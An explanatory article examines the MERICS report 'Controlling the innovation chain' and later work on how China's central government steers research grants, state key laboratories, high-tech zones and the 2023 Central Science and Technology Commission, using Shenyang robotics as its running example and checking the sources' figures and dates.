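# The MERICS report "Controlling the innovation chain" and China's science and technology strategy

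## What is the report, and what does it mean by an innovation chain?

*Controlling the Innovation Chain*, by Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau and Michael Laha, is a report on how China's government organizes science and technology. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, published it on 2 February 2023. For decades the Chinese state spread research money, laboratory titles and development zones widely, and gave scientists, firms and local officials growing freedom in using them. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha argue that the central government is now coordinating these instruments so that every step from basic research to mass production serves goals it has set. The main goal is technological self-reliance, which means making critical technologies at home so that no foreign state can cut China off.

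The German foundation Stiftung Mercator founded MERICS in 2013 and is its sole shareholder, according to MERICS's *Governance* page. In *Getting China right*, MERICS describes itself as Europe's largest research institute on contemporary China and reports a further 12 million euros from the foundation over five years. Groenewegen-Lau heads its program on science, technology and innovation. He spent more than ten years in China and earlier worked for China Policy, a research and advisory company in Beijing. Laha, who studied chemistry before turning to East Asia, wrote the report while at MERICS on a fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation. By September 2023 he was a consultant at the firm Sinolytics, according to the program of IGCC and MERICS's *Conference on the Chinese National Innovation and Techno-Industrial Eco-Systems* (2023). The two write for European heads of university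 and company laboratories and for European officials who make science policy. Much of their practical advice is about dealing with Chinese partners.

The report also had American support. In the acknowledgements, Groenewegen-Lau and Laha thank a project on Chinese innovation that the US State Department supports, and in particular a workshop in San Diego in October 2022. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) reissued the report in May 2023, and the title page of that edition says that support from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research made the report possible. Although the US is a party to the technology rivalry, its funding doesn't discredit the analysis, which draws heavily on Chinese government documents and data that others can check.

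Both editions have the same key findings, but the reissue contains at least one bad misprint. It puts a typical grant under the National Key R&D Projects, the main state research grant program, at 20 billion yuan. The original has 20 million, which fits the individual grants the report describes.

The report does not cover the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body that directs science and technology policy, because China created it in March 2023, a month after the report came out. Groenewegen-Lau's *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (2024) covers both the commission and the "new-style whole-of-nation system", the policy of mobilizing state bodies, universities and firms together for key technologies while keeping a market economy. He presented the paper at the IGCC and MERICS conference in Berlin in September 2023, and the two institutes published it on 29 February 2024.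 Below, "the report" means the February 2023 work and "the 2024 brief" means the later paper.

### One invention, from laboratory to factory

An innovation chain is the sequence of steps from basic research through development to mass production. *Re-engineering the Innovation Chain* (Naughton 2024) gives the most detailed account of these steps, dividing the chain into the development of knowledge, of technology and of a business. Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California San Diego, commented on drafts of the MERICS report and spoke at the same Berlin conference, so he shares the report's framework and is not an independent check on it.

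A hypothetical touch sensor for an industrial robot's hand shows how the chain works. University physicists notice that a new material's electrical resistance changes under pressure. This is basic research, which usually produces a journal paper. Applied researchers then test whether the effect is strong and repeatable enough to measure a grip, wiring up a single sample on a bench as proof of concept. Engineers build a prototype and run it for months in a real factory, with heat, oil and vibration. If it still works, a company sets up a pilot line, works out how to make 100,000 sensors of consistent quality at a tolerable price, and launches the product. The chain is complete when robot makers routinely order the sensor.

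Naughton identifies two places where inventions tend to get stuck. The first is between a scientific finding and a workable engineering solution. Once the physicists have their paper, they have little reason to spend three years working on oil resistance. The second is between a working technology and a product that sells. Even if the prototype is excellent, the robot maker already has a foreign supplier whose sensors are reliable.

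Chinese officials call the gap between academic research and industry the "two-layers problem", and complaints about it are old. In its *Recommendations on How to Implement Six Innovation-Driven Development Strategies* (2016), the Chinese think tank CIIDS blamed incentives. It said that researchers aim to publish while companies aim to make a profit, and that people in universities and institutes have better pensions, housing and health care, so few want to move to a company. By its figures, contracts to transfer patents in 2011 came to only 0.29 percent of the patents granted in China, compared with 5 percent in developed countries. CIIDS called the result a "breakup" of the innovation chain.

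### Why a government would want the whole chain

A big corporation can run all the steps itself. According to Naughton, this was normal in America in the middle of the twentieth century and in Japan from the 1960s. Later the chain split up among specialists across the world, and Chinese firms benefited greatly. They used chip designs from the British company ARM, and start-ups got money and business advice from Silicon Valley investors. But because Chinese firms were connected through foreign specialists, they never built direct links with one another. If the specialists leave, or their governments order them out, the chain will have gaps. A government that fears this has a reason to plan the connections as well as the research.

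Groenewegen-Lau and Laha give two further reasons. China's leaders want more economic value from what they spend on research. They also want to be able to steer that research, which the central government had trouble doing by the mid-2010s because there were so many overlapping funds, public laboratories and special zones. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha see the effort to connect the chain as part of a wider centralization of political power.

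It is uncertain whether a state can control such a chain. *Why China's switch to an 'innovation chain' matters to research partners* (2023), an article for Science|Business, calls innovation an "inherently uncertain process". The article does not argue the point at length, but the touch sensor illustrates it. When the physicists first see their effect, nobody can tell whether it will work in factory production or whether anyone will pay for it. If an official backs the material at that stage, most of the evidence does not exist yet. Waiting for a working prototype allows a better choice but leaves much less of the chain to direct. The state can use money and orders to increase the number of attempts and clear obstacles between the steps, but it still cannot know in advance which attempt will succeed.

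"Controlling the innovation chain" describes the goal of connecting the links as "largely aspirational" and expects it to remain largely so, given China's well-known trouble commercializing its own research. The title suggests much more control than the report attributes to Beijing. Naughton similarly finds the program ambitious in concept, yet "weakly planned, scattershot, and incremental".

### From core technologies to strangleholds

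The policy predates China's dispute with the United States. In 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, wrote in its science and technology plan for the years to 2020 that in areas vital to the economy and national security, "real core technologies cannot be bought". The Center for Strategic Translation quotes this line in *Key Core Technologies* but still considers the plan market-friendly, because Chinese firms were meant to learn these technologies by joining the global economy rather than withdrawing from it.

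Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan for manufacturing, followed in May 2015. In the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the State Council concedes that Chinese industry is "large but not strong" and depends heavily on foreign countries for key technologies and high-end equipment. From the start, the plan aimed to increase Chinese manufacturers' share of world markets and reduce dependence on foreign goods.

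A year later the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Innovation-Driven Development Strategy, which in the report's account enshrined the idea of the innovation chain. Xi Jinping had already used the term by September 2013, when, according to CIIDS, he told a Politburo study session to "deploy the innovation chain along the industrial chain". The 2016 document (CSET's *Outline of the National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy*) called for China's innovation chains to be "organically linked" and for research spending to reach 2.5 percent of GDP by 2020. Officials, who had previously looked mainly at research and development, were to allocate resources across supply, innovation and funding chains together. The drafters also complained that some critical core technologies were "controlled by others".

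In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The ban showed that Washington could cut Chinese firms off from technologies they could not replace. Chinese writers use the term "stranglehold technologies", from an expression for a grip on the neck, for technologies that China must get from abroad and could be denied. These are also called bottlenecks or chokepoints.

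The best-known list of these technologies is a series of 35 articles in *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, each on one technology. The first covers photolithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. According to the summary in CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies*, the best Chinese machine had a precision of 90 nanometers, the level of a processor that went on sale in 2004, while foreign machines had reached a dozen or so nanometers. *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (Naughton, Xiao and Xu, 2024) reproduces the first ten entries, which include computer operating systems, heavy gas turbines, radio-frequency chips for phones and touch sensors for industrial robots.

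The main text of Groenewegen-Lau's 2024 brief misdates this list to 2016, but the endnote correctly gives 2018. The Register's *The semi-secret list of techs* places the articles between April and July 2018, and in May 2026 *The Art of Governance* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CGTN, still gave 2018 as the date. The list appeared during the ZTE affair. A 2016 date would wrongly suggest that a government newspaper named the weak points before the United States put pressure on them. The government has published no authoritative list, so Groenewegen-Lau calls this one the best proxy for an official ranking.

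The articles' account of the causes of dependence is more useful than the ranking. CSET analyzed the series and found that the most acute chokepoints were high-end electronic components and special steels, markets dominated by one or a few companies based in the United States or other democracies. It also found that many Chinese firms, including state-owned ones, chose foreign parts because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and that breakthroughs at Chinese universities often found no commercial use. A stranglehold is therefore often the result of a broken innovation chain. Someone in China may well have invented the part, but nobody has developed it into a reliable product that a Chinese manufacturer would trust.

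In 2019 Li Keqiang, then premier, said the root of the problem lay further back along the chain, in weak basic research. In 2020, after heavy American sanctions on the telecommunications company Huawei, the leadership gave security much more weight in its development strategy, Naughton writes, and put self-reliance in science and technology into the Five-Year Plan for 2021–25. At the Party congress of October 2022 Xi called on the country to "resolutely win the battle over key and core technologies". He repeated the call for self-reliance on 2 February 2023, by coincidence the day the MERICS report appeared.

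### The thesis, and the change of motive

Groenewegen-Lau and Laha argue that China's science and technology policy is changing in three ways. The first is recentralization, in which the central government has merged funding programs, slowed its approval of new laboratories and zones, and arranged the existing ones in clearer hierarchies. The second is a realignment towards strategic needs, with researchers and zone managers under growing pressure to contribute to self-reliance. The third is a shift towards commercialization, with officials judging research more by the products it leads to and less by the number of papers.

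These aims can conflict, although the image of a chain implies that they fit together neatly. A domestic copy of a foreign component may advance self-reliance but be a poor commercial product while customers can still buy the original. Stronger central direction also reduces the local experimentation that produced successful zones such as those in Shenzhen and Suzhou.

"Controlling the innovation chain" argues throughout its three parts that the policy used to be driven by growth through an early lead in new industries, but is increasingly driven by security, meaning the breaking of foreign strangleholds. The Science|Business article says more sharply that Beijing once hoped to overtake the United States through a digital revolution, and now wants above all to keep its economy developing by securing access to critical technologies.

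The documents support a shift in emphasis from growth toward security, but not a complete change of motive. National security was already in the 2006 plan, and the plans of 2015 and 2016 pursued both aims. In the 2024 brief, Groenewegen-Lau points out that Xi demanded self-reliance in core digital technologies in April 2016, several years before the American sanctions. The sanctions made this existing policy urgent. The two motives are also hard to separate. The Center for Strategic Translation argues that the worry behind the 2016 strategy was less about military power than about foreigners holding China's future growth hostage, which is a fear about both security and growth.

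The two conflict when a Chinese firm can either buy a good foreign component or wait for a worse domestic one. Under the 2006 plan, buying the foreign component was a way to learn, but by 2023 officials were treating it as a vulnerability. Naughton expects the effort to replace foreign suppliers to impose significant economic costs on China.

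## How does Beijing steer research funding, laboratories and development zones?

Groenewegen-Lau and Laha examine how the central government uses grants, laboratory titles and development zones to direct research. Each instrument forms a pyramid, with a few large national programs at the top and many smaller ones below. The report concentrates on the layer just below the top, which consists of the National Key R&D Projects, the state key laboratories and the high-tech zones. Beijing decides who gets the money or the title, what they must do for it and whether they keep it, but it does not manage most of these projects, laboratories and zones from day to day.

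The report's running example is robotics in Shenyang, an industrial city in northeastern China. The Shenyang Institute of Automation belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and houses a state key laboratory for robotics. The robot manufacturer Siasun began as a spin-off from the institute. Its founder, Qu Daokui, has often spoken of ending China's reliance on imported robots.

### Research grants

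Until the mid-2010s, the central government ran many separate grant programs. The 973 program paid for basic research and the 863 program for high technology, while others covered industrial research, public welfare and international cooperation. A 2015 reform plan began to merge them. Three main streams remained: the megaprojects, the National Key R&D Projects, and grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which mostly supports basic research. In 2018, the government put the foundation under the science ministry so that one ministry could oversee the whole system.

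The reformers mainly wanted efficiency at first, but Groenewegen-Lau and Laha write that the emphasis later moved to national priorities, in step with Xi's speeches. Merging the old programs made this shift easier, because they had kept basic and applied research apart. The officials who write calls for the National Key R&D Projects can now ask a university physicist for work that leads towards a product. Universities and research laboratories still win most of these grants.

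The report gives the number and typical size of the grants but no yearly totals. Multiplying its figures gives a rough idea:

| Program | Number | Typical funding | Rough yearly sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 16 in total | 50 billion yuan each over 2017–2035 | 45 billion yuan |
| National Key R&D Projects | 900 new projects a year | 20 million yuan each over 3–5 years | 18 billion yuan |
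| Natural science foundation | 20,000 new grants a year | 570,000 yuan each over 4 years | 11 billion yuan |

The middle row is the most reliable. *(Re)Centralization* (Xiao and Xu, 2024) puts spending on the National Key R&D Projects at a total of 76 billion yuan from 2016 to 2020, or about 15 billion a year.

The report's sum for the foundation is probably too low. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* for 2025 lists 58,800 projects funded by the foundation, nearly three times the report's figure. The number of projects may have grown, but the report may also have counted only the foundation's standard grants. The megaproject figure is the least reliable because it was calculated as if spending were equal every year.

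Even with the megaprojects, the three streams make up only about 3 percent of the 2.44 trillion yuan that China spent on research and development in 2020. Much larger sums reach researchers through companies and university budgets. *China's Endless Frontier* (Laha 2024) reports that the Education Ministry alone spent 403 billion yuan on higher education in 2023. The grants can still influence what leading scientists work on, but by themselves they don't give Beijing control over Chinese research.

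Groenewegen-Lau and Laha built their own dataset of National Key R&D Projects from the science ministry's online records. They worked out how the ministry numbers its projects, searched by hand for missing numbers, and concluded that the gaps were canceled projects. The dataset lists 5,262 projects launched between 2016 and 2021 under 96 topics, from quantum control to the clean use of coal. It is the most original evidence in the report, but it has one serious limitation, because in 2018 the ministry stopped publishing how much each project received. Readers can see which topics had projects, but not whether money moved towards stranglehold technologies in later years.

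#### Who sets the problem

In an ordinary grant competition, scientists propose what they want to study within a broad topic. Many calls for the National Key R&D Projects now include "open competitions", in which officials and companies set a problem and researchers compete to solve it. For the touch sensor described earlier, a robot maker might ask for one that survives a year of oil and vibration and costs no more than the imported version. Any team could then apply.

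Of all the changes to the grants, this one does the most to connect the innovation chain, because it involves the eventual user from the start. It suits problems that someone can already specify, such as copying a foreign component, much better than discoveries that nobody has thought to ask for. Naughton found that innovation consortia, alliances of institutes and companies that the government forms around an engineering target, also put specific tasks out to open bidding. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha don't say how many competitions took place or how often the winners delivered, so the method's effect remains unknown.

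Beijing also has to share control of some grants with the provinces. Local governments' spending on science and technology overtook the central government's in 2007, and Xiao and Xu describe joint projects that draw on this local money. In 2021 a participating province had to pay one yuan for every two from the center, and by 2022 it had to match the center's money in full. In return, the provinces gained considerable influence over the projects. In the first one, on broadband networks, applicants from outside Guangdong needed the approval of Guangdong's science office before they could lead certain tasks, and that office also chose the body that evaluated them. By 2023 most joint projects concerned agriculture in poorer provinces, while technology-rich Shanghai took no part. Xiao and Xu conclude that giving the provinces this influence makes the projects less effective for national goals.

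#### Grants in Shenyang

The Shenyang Institute of Automation won 17 National Key R&D Projects between 2016 and 2021. In 2016 it received 156 million yuan for deep-sea technology. The institute's robotics laboratory led work on police drones, funded by a 2018 grant of 24 million yuan. The team showed a prototype to representatives of the Ministry of Public Security and the Academy of Military Sciences. Nationwide, 124 projects had robotics terms in their titles, about 2.4 percent of the total.

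Siasun won 17 million yuan in 2017, according to the report, to develop algorithms that predict human behavior so that people and robots can work together better. But the Chinese project title in the report's endnote describes an instrument for testing the overall performance of industrial robots. One of the two descriptions must be wrong or badly incomplete. The difference matters because test equipment is close to the factory end of the innovation chain, while behavior prediction is much closer to research. Siasun says the project led to 18 patents, but the report does not say whether any of them ended up in a product.

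### Laboratories

The state key laboratory program began in 1984. State key laboratories are usually existing laboratories that applied for the title, which brings steady yearly funding and a review every five years. Weinstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *China's State Key Laboratory System*, found an average of 66 full-time staff at the 92 government-run laboratories for which they had figures. The science ministry, the Education Ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences together budgeted about 5.9 billion yuan for key laboratories and related facilities in 2019.

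The report counts 533 of these laboratories. Above them are 20 national laboratories and national research centers, which are larger and work across disciplines. Another 191 national engineering research centers turn science into products for domestic industry. These figures leave out defense laboratories. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025) profiles 98 of them, in a parallel network that dates from 1991.

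In 2018 the government announced that it would have 700 state key laboratories by 2020, 270 of them in companies. It missed both targets. Weinstein and colleagues cite official counts of 501 laboratories in 2018 and 515 in 2019, and they identified 184 in companies. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha attribute the slowdown to official concern about inefficiency and poor quality. That is plausible, but the government set the 700 target two years after its 2016 strategy had put quality before quantity. It may have chosen to slow down or simply failed to meet its targets, and the laboratory counts don't show which.

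Beijing also kept creating new kinds of research center. By September 2023, according to Xiao and Xu, it had 22 National Centers of Technological Innovation, which are supposed to connect research with industry. One, for high-speed rail, depended on a planned 14.2 billion yuan from the state-owned train maker CRRC. CRRC, which had profit targets to meet, withheld the money from the non-profit center. In 2021 the government changed the rules so that local governments became the main backers. Laha reports that the Education Ministry also planned 100 more engineering research centers and 30 new research platforms for universities. In 2023 a senior ministry official complained that laboratories and centers had grown unchecked.

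#### How many are in companies?

Company laboratories are supposed to work closer to the market than university ones and help set technical standards. Huawei and ZTE both have them. The 184 company laboratories make up 35 percent of the official total of 533, or 39 percent of the 469 in the dataset that Weinstein and colleagues compiled. The title of an exhibit in the report, "Majority of state key labs in China are enterprise based", is therefore wrong for the system as a whole.

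The chart under that title covers only laboratories established from 2006 to 2021, and the claim may be roughly right for those. China had already set up 156 state key laboratories by 1997, so at most 377 of the 533 came later, and 184 would be about half of those. The trend towards companies is real, but a reader who sees only the title would greatly overestimate it.

CSET's *Map of China's State Key Laboratory System* explains that the dataset also includes laboratories that no longer operate. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha added each laboratory's approval year and 53 laboratories that provinces and ministries run jointly, and they kept laboratories that had lost their title after a poor review. Their chart is therefore a good record of approvals, but it doesn't reliably show how many laboratories were operating in a given year.

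#### The re-selection

Beijing exerted its strongest control over the laboratories through a plan to make them compete for their titles again. It asked them to show that their work served national needs, solved problems in key technologies and had high international standing. Those that passed would join a new system of "national key laboratories", which are separate from the larger national laboratories, while the rest would lose central support. Laboratory heads responded immediately by holding conferences on their new direction. When the report appeared, the process was due to run until 2025.

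The restructuring phase for the national key laboratories ended roughly on time. In June 2025, *Thoughts on the Construction and Operation Management of National Key Laboratories* (Wu Chengchun and Xu Rong, 2025) described it as complete. Wu and Xu, who work at one of the new laboratories, at an agricultural university in Wuhan, write that the surviving laboratories have clearer roles, narrower research programs and a wider range of host institutions. They add that the laboratories still need a proper funding mechanism, newer equipment and a better method of evaluation, and they urge the government not to let the laboratories' standing weaken. People who run a laboratory have an obvious interest in asking for more money, but the list suggests that Beijing decided which laboratories would hold the title before it decided how to fund and evaluate their work.

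Wu and Xu don't say how many key laboratories survived the re-selection. The national statistical communiqué for 2021 counted 533. The communiqué for 2025 counts 207 national engineering research centers but gives no number for key laboratories. It is therefore unclear whether the re-selection removed many weak laboratories or mostly renamed existing ones. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality reports that the city has three national laboratories, the highest tier, and two branches of others, all working on major national tasks.

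### Judging research by its use

A laboratory's title and a scientist's career both depend on evaluation, so the criteria affect all the policy instruments. For decades Chinese evaluators counted papers. In 2012, for example, reviewers conducting the first official review of the robotics laboratory in Shenyang rated it "good" and advised it to publish more in journals listed in the Science Citation Index, a database of established journals. By 2017 the laboratory claimed 149 papers, 64 of them in such journals, and reviewers rated it "excellent". Three years later the government signaled that it was turning away from the index as a measure of performance.

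The most important new rules, the General Office of the State Council's (2021) *Guiding Opinions on Improving the Evaluation Mechanism for Scientific and Technological Achievements*, set different standards for different types of research. Other scientists should judge basic research, mainly by a few representative works. Users in industry should judge applied research, by measures such as a prototype's performance. For technology that is ready for industry, the main measures include market share and the value of contracts. Evaluators may still count papers, but not as the only quantitative measure. The rules also make the commercial use of research a "core requirement" when officials assess universities, public institutes and state-owned companies.

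The 2023 report mistakenly says that these rules "downplayed" technology transfer and contributions to industry and society, when the rules emphasize them. This is almost certainly a slip of wording, because a page later the report says that updated criteria confirm the growing importance of commercialization. The IGCC edition of Groenewegen-Lau and Laha repeats the mistake. The corrected passage supports the report's thesis better than the printed one.

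Naughton writes that under the new criteria, research institutes gain much less from publishing and more from working with manufacturers. Official statistics appear consistent with this. According to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026), the value of technology contracts rose from 2.8 trillion yuan in 2020 to 7.6 trillion in 2025, while research spending rose from 2.44 trillion to 3.93 trillion. The newspaper takes this as a sign of better commercialization.

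The rise in contracts is weak evidence of that. The contract total is almost twice China's spending on research and development, so it must cover a great deal besides new research results. Since 2021 officials have also judged research partly by contract value, which gives institutions a reason to sign and register more contracts. The lack of reported growth in a state fund for commercializing research is evidence to the contrary. Xiao and Xu put the fund at 36 sub-funds worth 62.4 billion yuan at the end of 2022, and the statistical communiqué gives the same figures for 2025.

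### Development zones

High-tech zones are meant to bring companies and research institutes together in one place. Local governments offer land, incubators and other support to innovative companies, and the central government grants the zones national status. China has created 173 of these zones since 1988. They produced 13.4 percent of its GDP in 2021 and host 84 percent of the state key laboratories. In 2020 the State Council tasked them with "conquering a number of key and core technologies".

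The central government controls development zones in three main ways. It can refuse new titles, and it approved only five zones between January 2018 and the report's completion in late 2022. It can change the criteria for judging zones, as the science ministry did in 2021. It can also encourage successful zones to absorb small or inactive ones, and it has grouped many zones into 23 larger "indigenous innovation demonstration zones". Because a zone often overlaps with a city district, a merger can also mean reorganizing local government.

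Beijing has conflicting aims for its high-tech zones. The science ministry wanted 240 of them by 2020 and missed that target by a wide margin. Its next plan still aimed for 220 by 2025, with one in every prefecture-level city, the tier of government below the province. Fewer zones would let Beijing concentrate money and talent, whereas a zone in every city spreads them out and pleases local officials. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha acknowledge this tension. The zones are the weakest of their three cases for recentralization because, as they also note, Beijing never announced a reform of the zones as it did for grants and laboratories, and consolidation remains uneven.

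"Controlling the innovation chain" takes its zone data from a government catalogue of December 2018, updated with later official announcements. The count ends in 2022, and the science section of the 2025 communiqué gives no newer figure, so it is uncertain whether the ministry reached 220. Counting only nationally designated zones also leaves out much of what cities build themselves. Naughton describes 53 industrial parks under construction in Shanghai, each for a particular industry. He also finds that existing high-tech zones are gaining executive authority, which would make them more useful to Beijing but also give local managers more power.

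The institute and Siasun are both headquartered in Shenyang's Hunnan District, which took shape between 2001 and 2014 and controls much of the city's industry and research. By the time of the report, the district's planned "science and technology city" had attracted more than 80 industrial projects worth 115.6 billion yuan. New infrastructure is planned to connect it with a cluster around Northeastern University by 2035. The local high-tech zone is part of a larger demonstration zone that Shenyang shares with the port city of Dalian.

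The example shows how grants, a laboratory title and a zone can all support the same small group of people. It is weaker evidence that the policy created the connections between them. Siasun came out of the institute, and Qu sits on the academic committee that steers the robotics laboratory, so research and industry in Shenyang had close ties of their own. The laboratory's director, Yu Haibin, even said in 2016 that its mission was not to supply industry with mature technologies. The report does not include a case where a university laboratory and a manufacturer had never worked together before, which would be a harder test of the policy.

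## What did the 2023 commission add, and does Beijing concentrate its resources on AI?

The science ministry oversaw most of these grants, laboratories and zones until March 2023. That month the Party's Central Committee and the State Council placed the Central Science and Technology Commission above it. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) describe the change in detail in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*. Part of their account is forecast, because they wrote before the commission had announced any members.

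### A Party body in charge of science policy

Until 2023, science policy was coordinated by four leading small groups, which were committees of senior officials under the State Council. Li Keqiang chaired the main one as premier, and the other three dealt with reform of the innovation system, the long-term science plan for 2021–2035 and the building of national laboratories. The commission absorbed all four and has more power than they had. It makes policy and can issue rules in its own name, while the groups mostly coordinated ministries. It is also a Party body whose decisions the State Council must follow, so the State Council no longer leads the design of science policy.

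The commission's formal tasks are to strengthen Party leadership over science, deliberate on national strategies, choose major research projects, allocate resources to the national laboratories, and promote the joint development of civilian and military technology. Its work is mainly civilian, because separate Party and military bodies still run weapons research.

Naughton and colleagues expected Xi to chair the commission, with Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as his deputy, but Ding is the director instead. Ding trained as a materials scientist, worked for years at a research institute in Shanghai, and later spent a decade as Xi's chief of staff. His role as director became public in June 2024, according to *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung 2025). Tai Ming Cheung directs IGCC and co-wrote the 2023 paper.

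The error matters because the 2023 paper assumed Xi's leadership when it predicted that the commission would dominate the system. Cheung replies that Ding reports to Xi, who has the final say. This is very likely, since Xi heads the Party and the military, but there is little direct evidence of how he takes part in the commission's work.

Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) reports that Ding still held the title in January 2026, when he addressed a national science conference. He was still speaking for the government on science later that year. In July he urged the country's leading academicians to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026). In October he received foreign scientists in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *Chinese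 vice premier meets foreign representatives attending International Science Council meeting* (2026). Neither of the later articles mentions the commission.

The commission has done little in public. It first met on 10 July 2023, but state media reported the meeting only on 21 August, according to The Diplomat. Cheung says the media never reported it, which appears to be a mistake. In a performance report from Beijing's city science committee, he found evidence that the commission had held three full meetings by early 2024. The only member he could confirm besides Ding was the minister of natural resources. More than ten provinces had set up matching commissions by mid-2024, many of them led jointly by the provincial Party secretary and the governor.

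Yin Hejun, the science minister, said in July 2024 that the commission had approved several major national projects. According to Cheung, the government had announced only one, on deep-earth exploration and mineral resources. The Diplomat had predicted that the commission would grow into a powerful regulator, as the Cyberspace Administration of China had for the internet, and would quickly seek new laws to extend its control. Cheung's account from late 2025 describes meetings, projects and provincial branches, but no regulation published in the commission's name. The commission clearly has the authority to direct Chinese science, but outsiders can see very little of how it does so.

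### A smaller science ministry

The Ministry of Science and Technology houses the commission's office and does its staff work, which brings it closer to the top leadership. In exchange it gave up much of its direct control over money. Four agencies that manage research projects moved elsewhere:

| Agency | New supervisor | Science budget in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| High-Tech R&D Center | Natural science foundation | 13.3 billion yuan |
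| 21st Century Agenda Center (environment and resources) | Natural science foundation | 5.6 billion yuan |
| Biotech Center | Health commission | 2.9 billion yuan |
| Rural Technology Center | Agriculture ministry | 2.2 billion yuan |

The first of these agencies manages most of the National Key R&D Projects, so the change directly affects the grants that Groenewegen-Lau and Laha studied. Officials described the aim as "separating athletes from referees," meaning that the ministry should set strategy and professional managers should choose the projects. The government had tried this in 2018, but the ministry kept control of the four agencies, and Naughton and colleagues infer that its officials continued to favor their own projects and researchers. The biologist Rao Yi and two colleagues had proposed a similar reform in 2004.

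The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology took over the high-tech zones, along with the markets and agencies that help researchers sell their technology. The science ministry is supposed to manage the whole innovation chain, but the industry ministry now supervises much of the route from laboratory to factory. If a university's touch sensor has no buyer, each ministry can blame the other. Naughton and colleagues expected such conflicts, and in 2023 some Chinese commentators said the transfer was still in dispute.

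Even so, "Controlling the innovation chain" judges most of the reorganization to be reasonable if one accepts Beijing's decision to make research serve immediate policy goals. Its best example is the protection of basic research. Mobilizing for urgent targets tends to draw money away from basic research, but moving two large agencies to the natural science foundation puts more grants under an institution that supports it. Basic research rose from 8 percent of government science spending in 2018 to 11.8 percent in 2022. But its share of all research and development spending, including that of companies, fell from 6.5 to 6.3 percent in 2022, short of the 8 percent target for 2025. Officials have also widened the definition of basic research to include more work with a practical goal.

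"Controlling the innovation chain" approves only of how Beijing reorganized the system. It predicts that the underlying policy will be "very costly" because it subordinates research to security, cuts scientists off from foreign colleagues and narrows the use of market incentives.

### From the atomic bomb to innovation consortia

The commission's main purpose is to run the whole-of-nation system, which originated in China's nuclear weapons program. In 1962, after the split with the Soviet Union, the Party created a Central Special Commission under Premier Zhou Enlai. Zhou led both this body and the government, so he could coordinate 26 ministries and 900 other organizations. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and launched its first satellite in 1970. The 2024 brief dates this effort to the late 1960s and early 1970s, which is too late to include the first bomb test.

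Groenewegen-Lau goes straight from Zhou's commission to the 2023 one, but Naughton and colleagues count two similar bodies in between. China set up the first after Western countries restricted technology exports in 1989, and the second after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. This history strengthens the view that the 2023 commission is a response to foreign pressure, although planning for the reorganization began in 2018.

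The bomb program is an imperfect model for an innovation chain. Cheung writes that the weapons scientists had to do mostly original work because they could not obtain foreign technology, but that China then produced few of the weapons. The program showed that mobilization could work for research and prototypes, but not that the state could organize mass production at a tolerable price. Naughton and colleagues dispute the originality, saying that past drives relied heavily on absorbing and copying foreign technology.

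The Party made the "new-style" system an official goal in October 2019, and a commission chaired by Xi adopted a resolution on it in September 2022. Under the old system, the state commandeered scarce people and materials for a few weapons. The new one is meant to cover many more fields, involve private firms, and use contracts, competition and private money. Cheung cites the Chang'e 4 moon probe, for which institutions outside the aerospace industry could bid for research tasks.

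The main organizational tool is the innovation consortium, in which one company or institute is responsible for meeting the government's target and divides the work among the other members. Cheung counts two dozen central-level consortia, all led by state-owned companies, in fields such as industrial software, machine tools, advanced materials and computing networks. Provinces, cities and companies have formed thousands more, most of which are more loosely organized and more commercial.

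Naughton and colleagues describe one national consortium in detail. It aims to develop a set of high-frequency devices made of gallium nitride, a semiconductor suited to 5G base stations and military equipment. A research center of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group leads 21 participants. Eleven of these are companies, only two of them private. Together with Cheung's list, this case suggests that private firms have a much smaller part in the top consortia than the official description implies, though one case cannot represent the whole system.

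### Exports instead of medals

Chinese officials also use the term "whole-of-nation system" for the program that trains the country's Olympic athletes. Groenewegen-Lau argues that technology policy works similarly. Local competitions produce candidates, a national program selects the best, and the central government leaves daily management to trusted partners. Performance against foreigners then shows whether the selection worked, as measured by medals for athletes and exports for companies. Beijing also lets foreign firms such as Apple and Tesla sell in China under controlled conditions, and watches how much of the market their Chinese competitors win.

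Beijing seeks self-reliance but cares a lot about foreign customers because their purchases help it judge the quality of Chinese products. It does not trust figures from local officials, who have reasons to exaggerate the success of companies they have supported. A German robot maker's purchase of the Shenyang-style touch sensor would be better evidence of the sensor's quality than a report from the local science office.

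Exports are a poorer measure of success for stranglehold technologies. A Chinese company that supplied domestic factories with a component they could no longer import would have achieved the policy's aim without selling anything abroad. Future industries, the official label for fields that are not yet mature, have hardly any exports to count. Beijing also has to choose which technologies to compete in, unlike an Olympic team, whose list of events is fixed.

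### Where AI fits in

AI is one of 16 fields in China's second round of megaprojects. The first round, which ran from 2006 to 2020, also had 16 fields and supported the BeiDou satellite navigation system, 5G and the C919 airliner. The second began with 15 fields in the science plan for 2016–20, and the government added "new generation artificial intelligence" in 2017. The other fields include aircraft engines, quantum computing, seeds, cleaner coal, smart grids and environmental management around Beijing. Big data and robotics, which are close to AI, have their own megaprojects. The government has also named 17 pilot zones for AI, which spread the effort across many cities.

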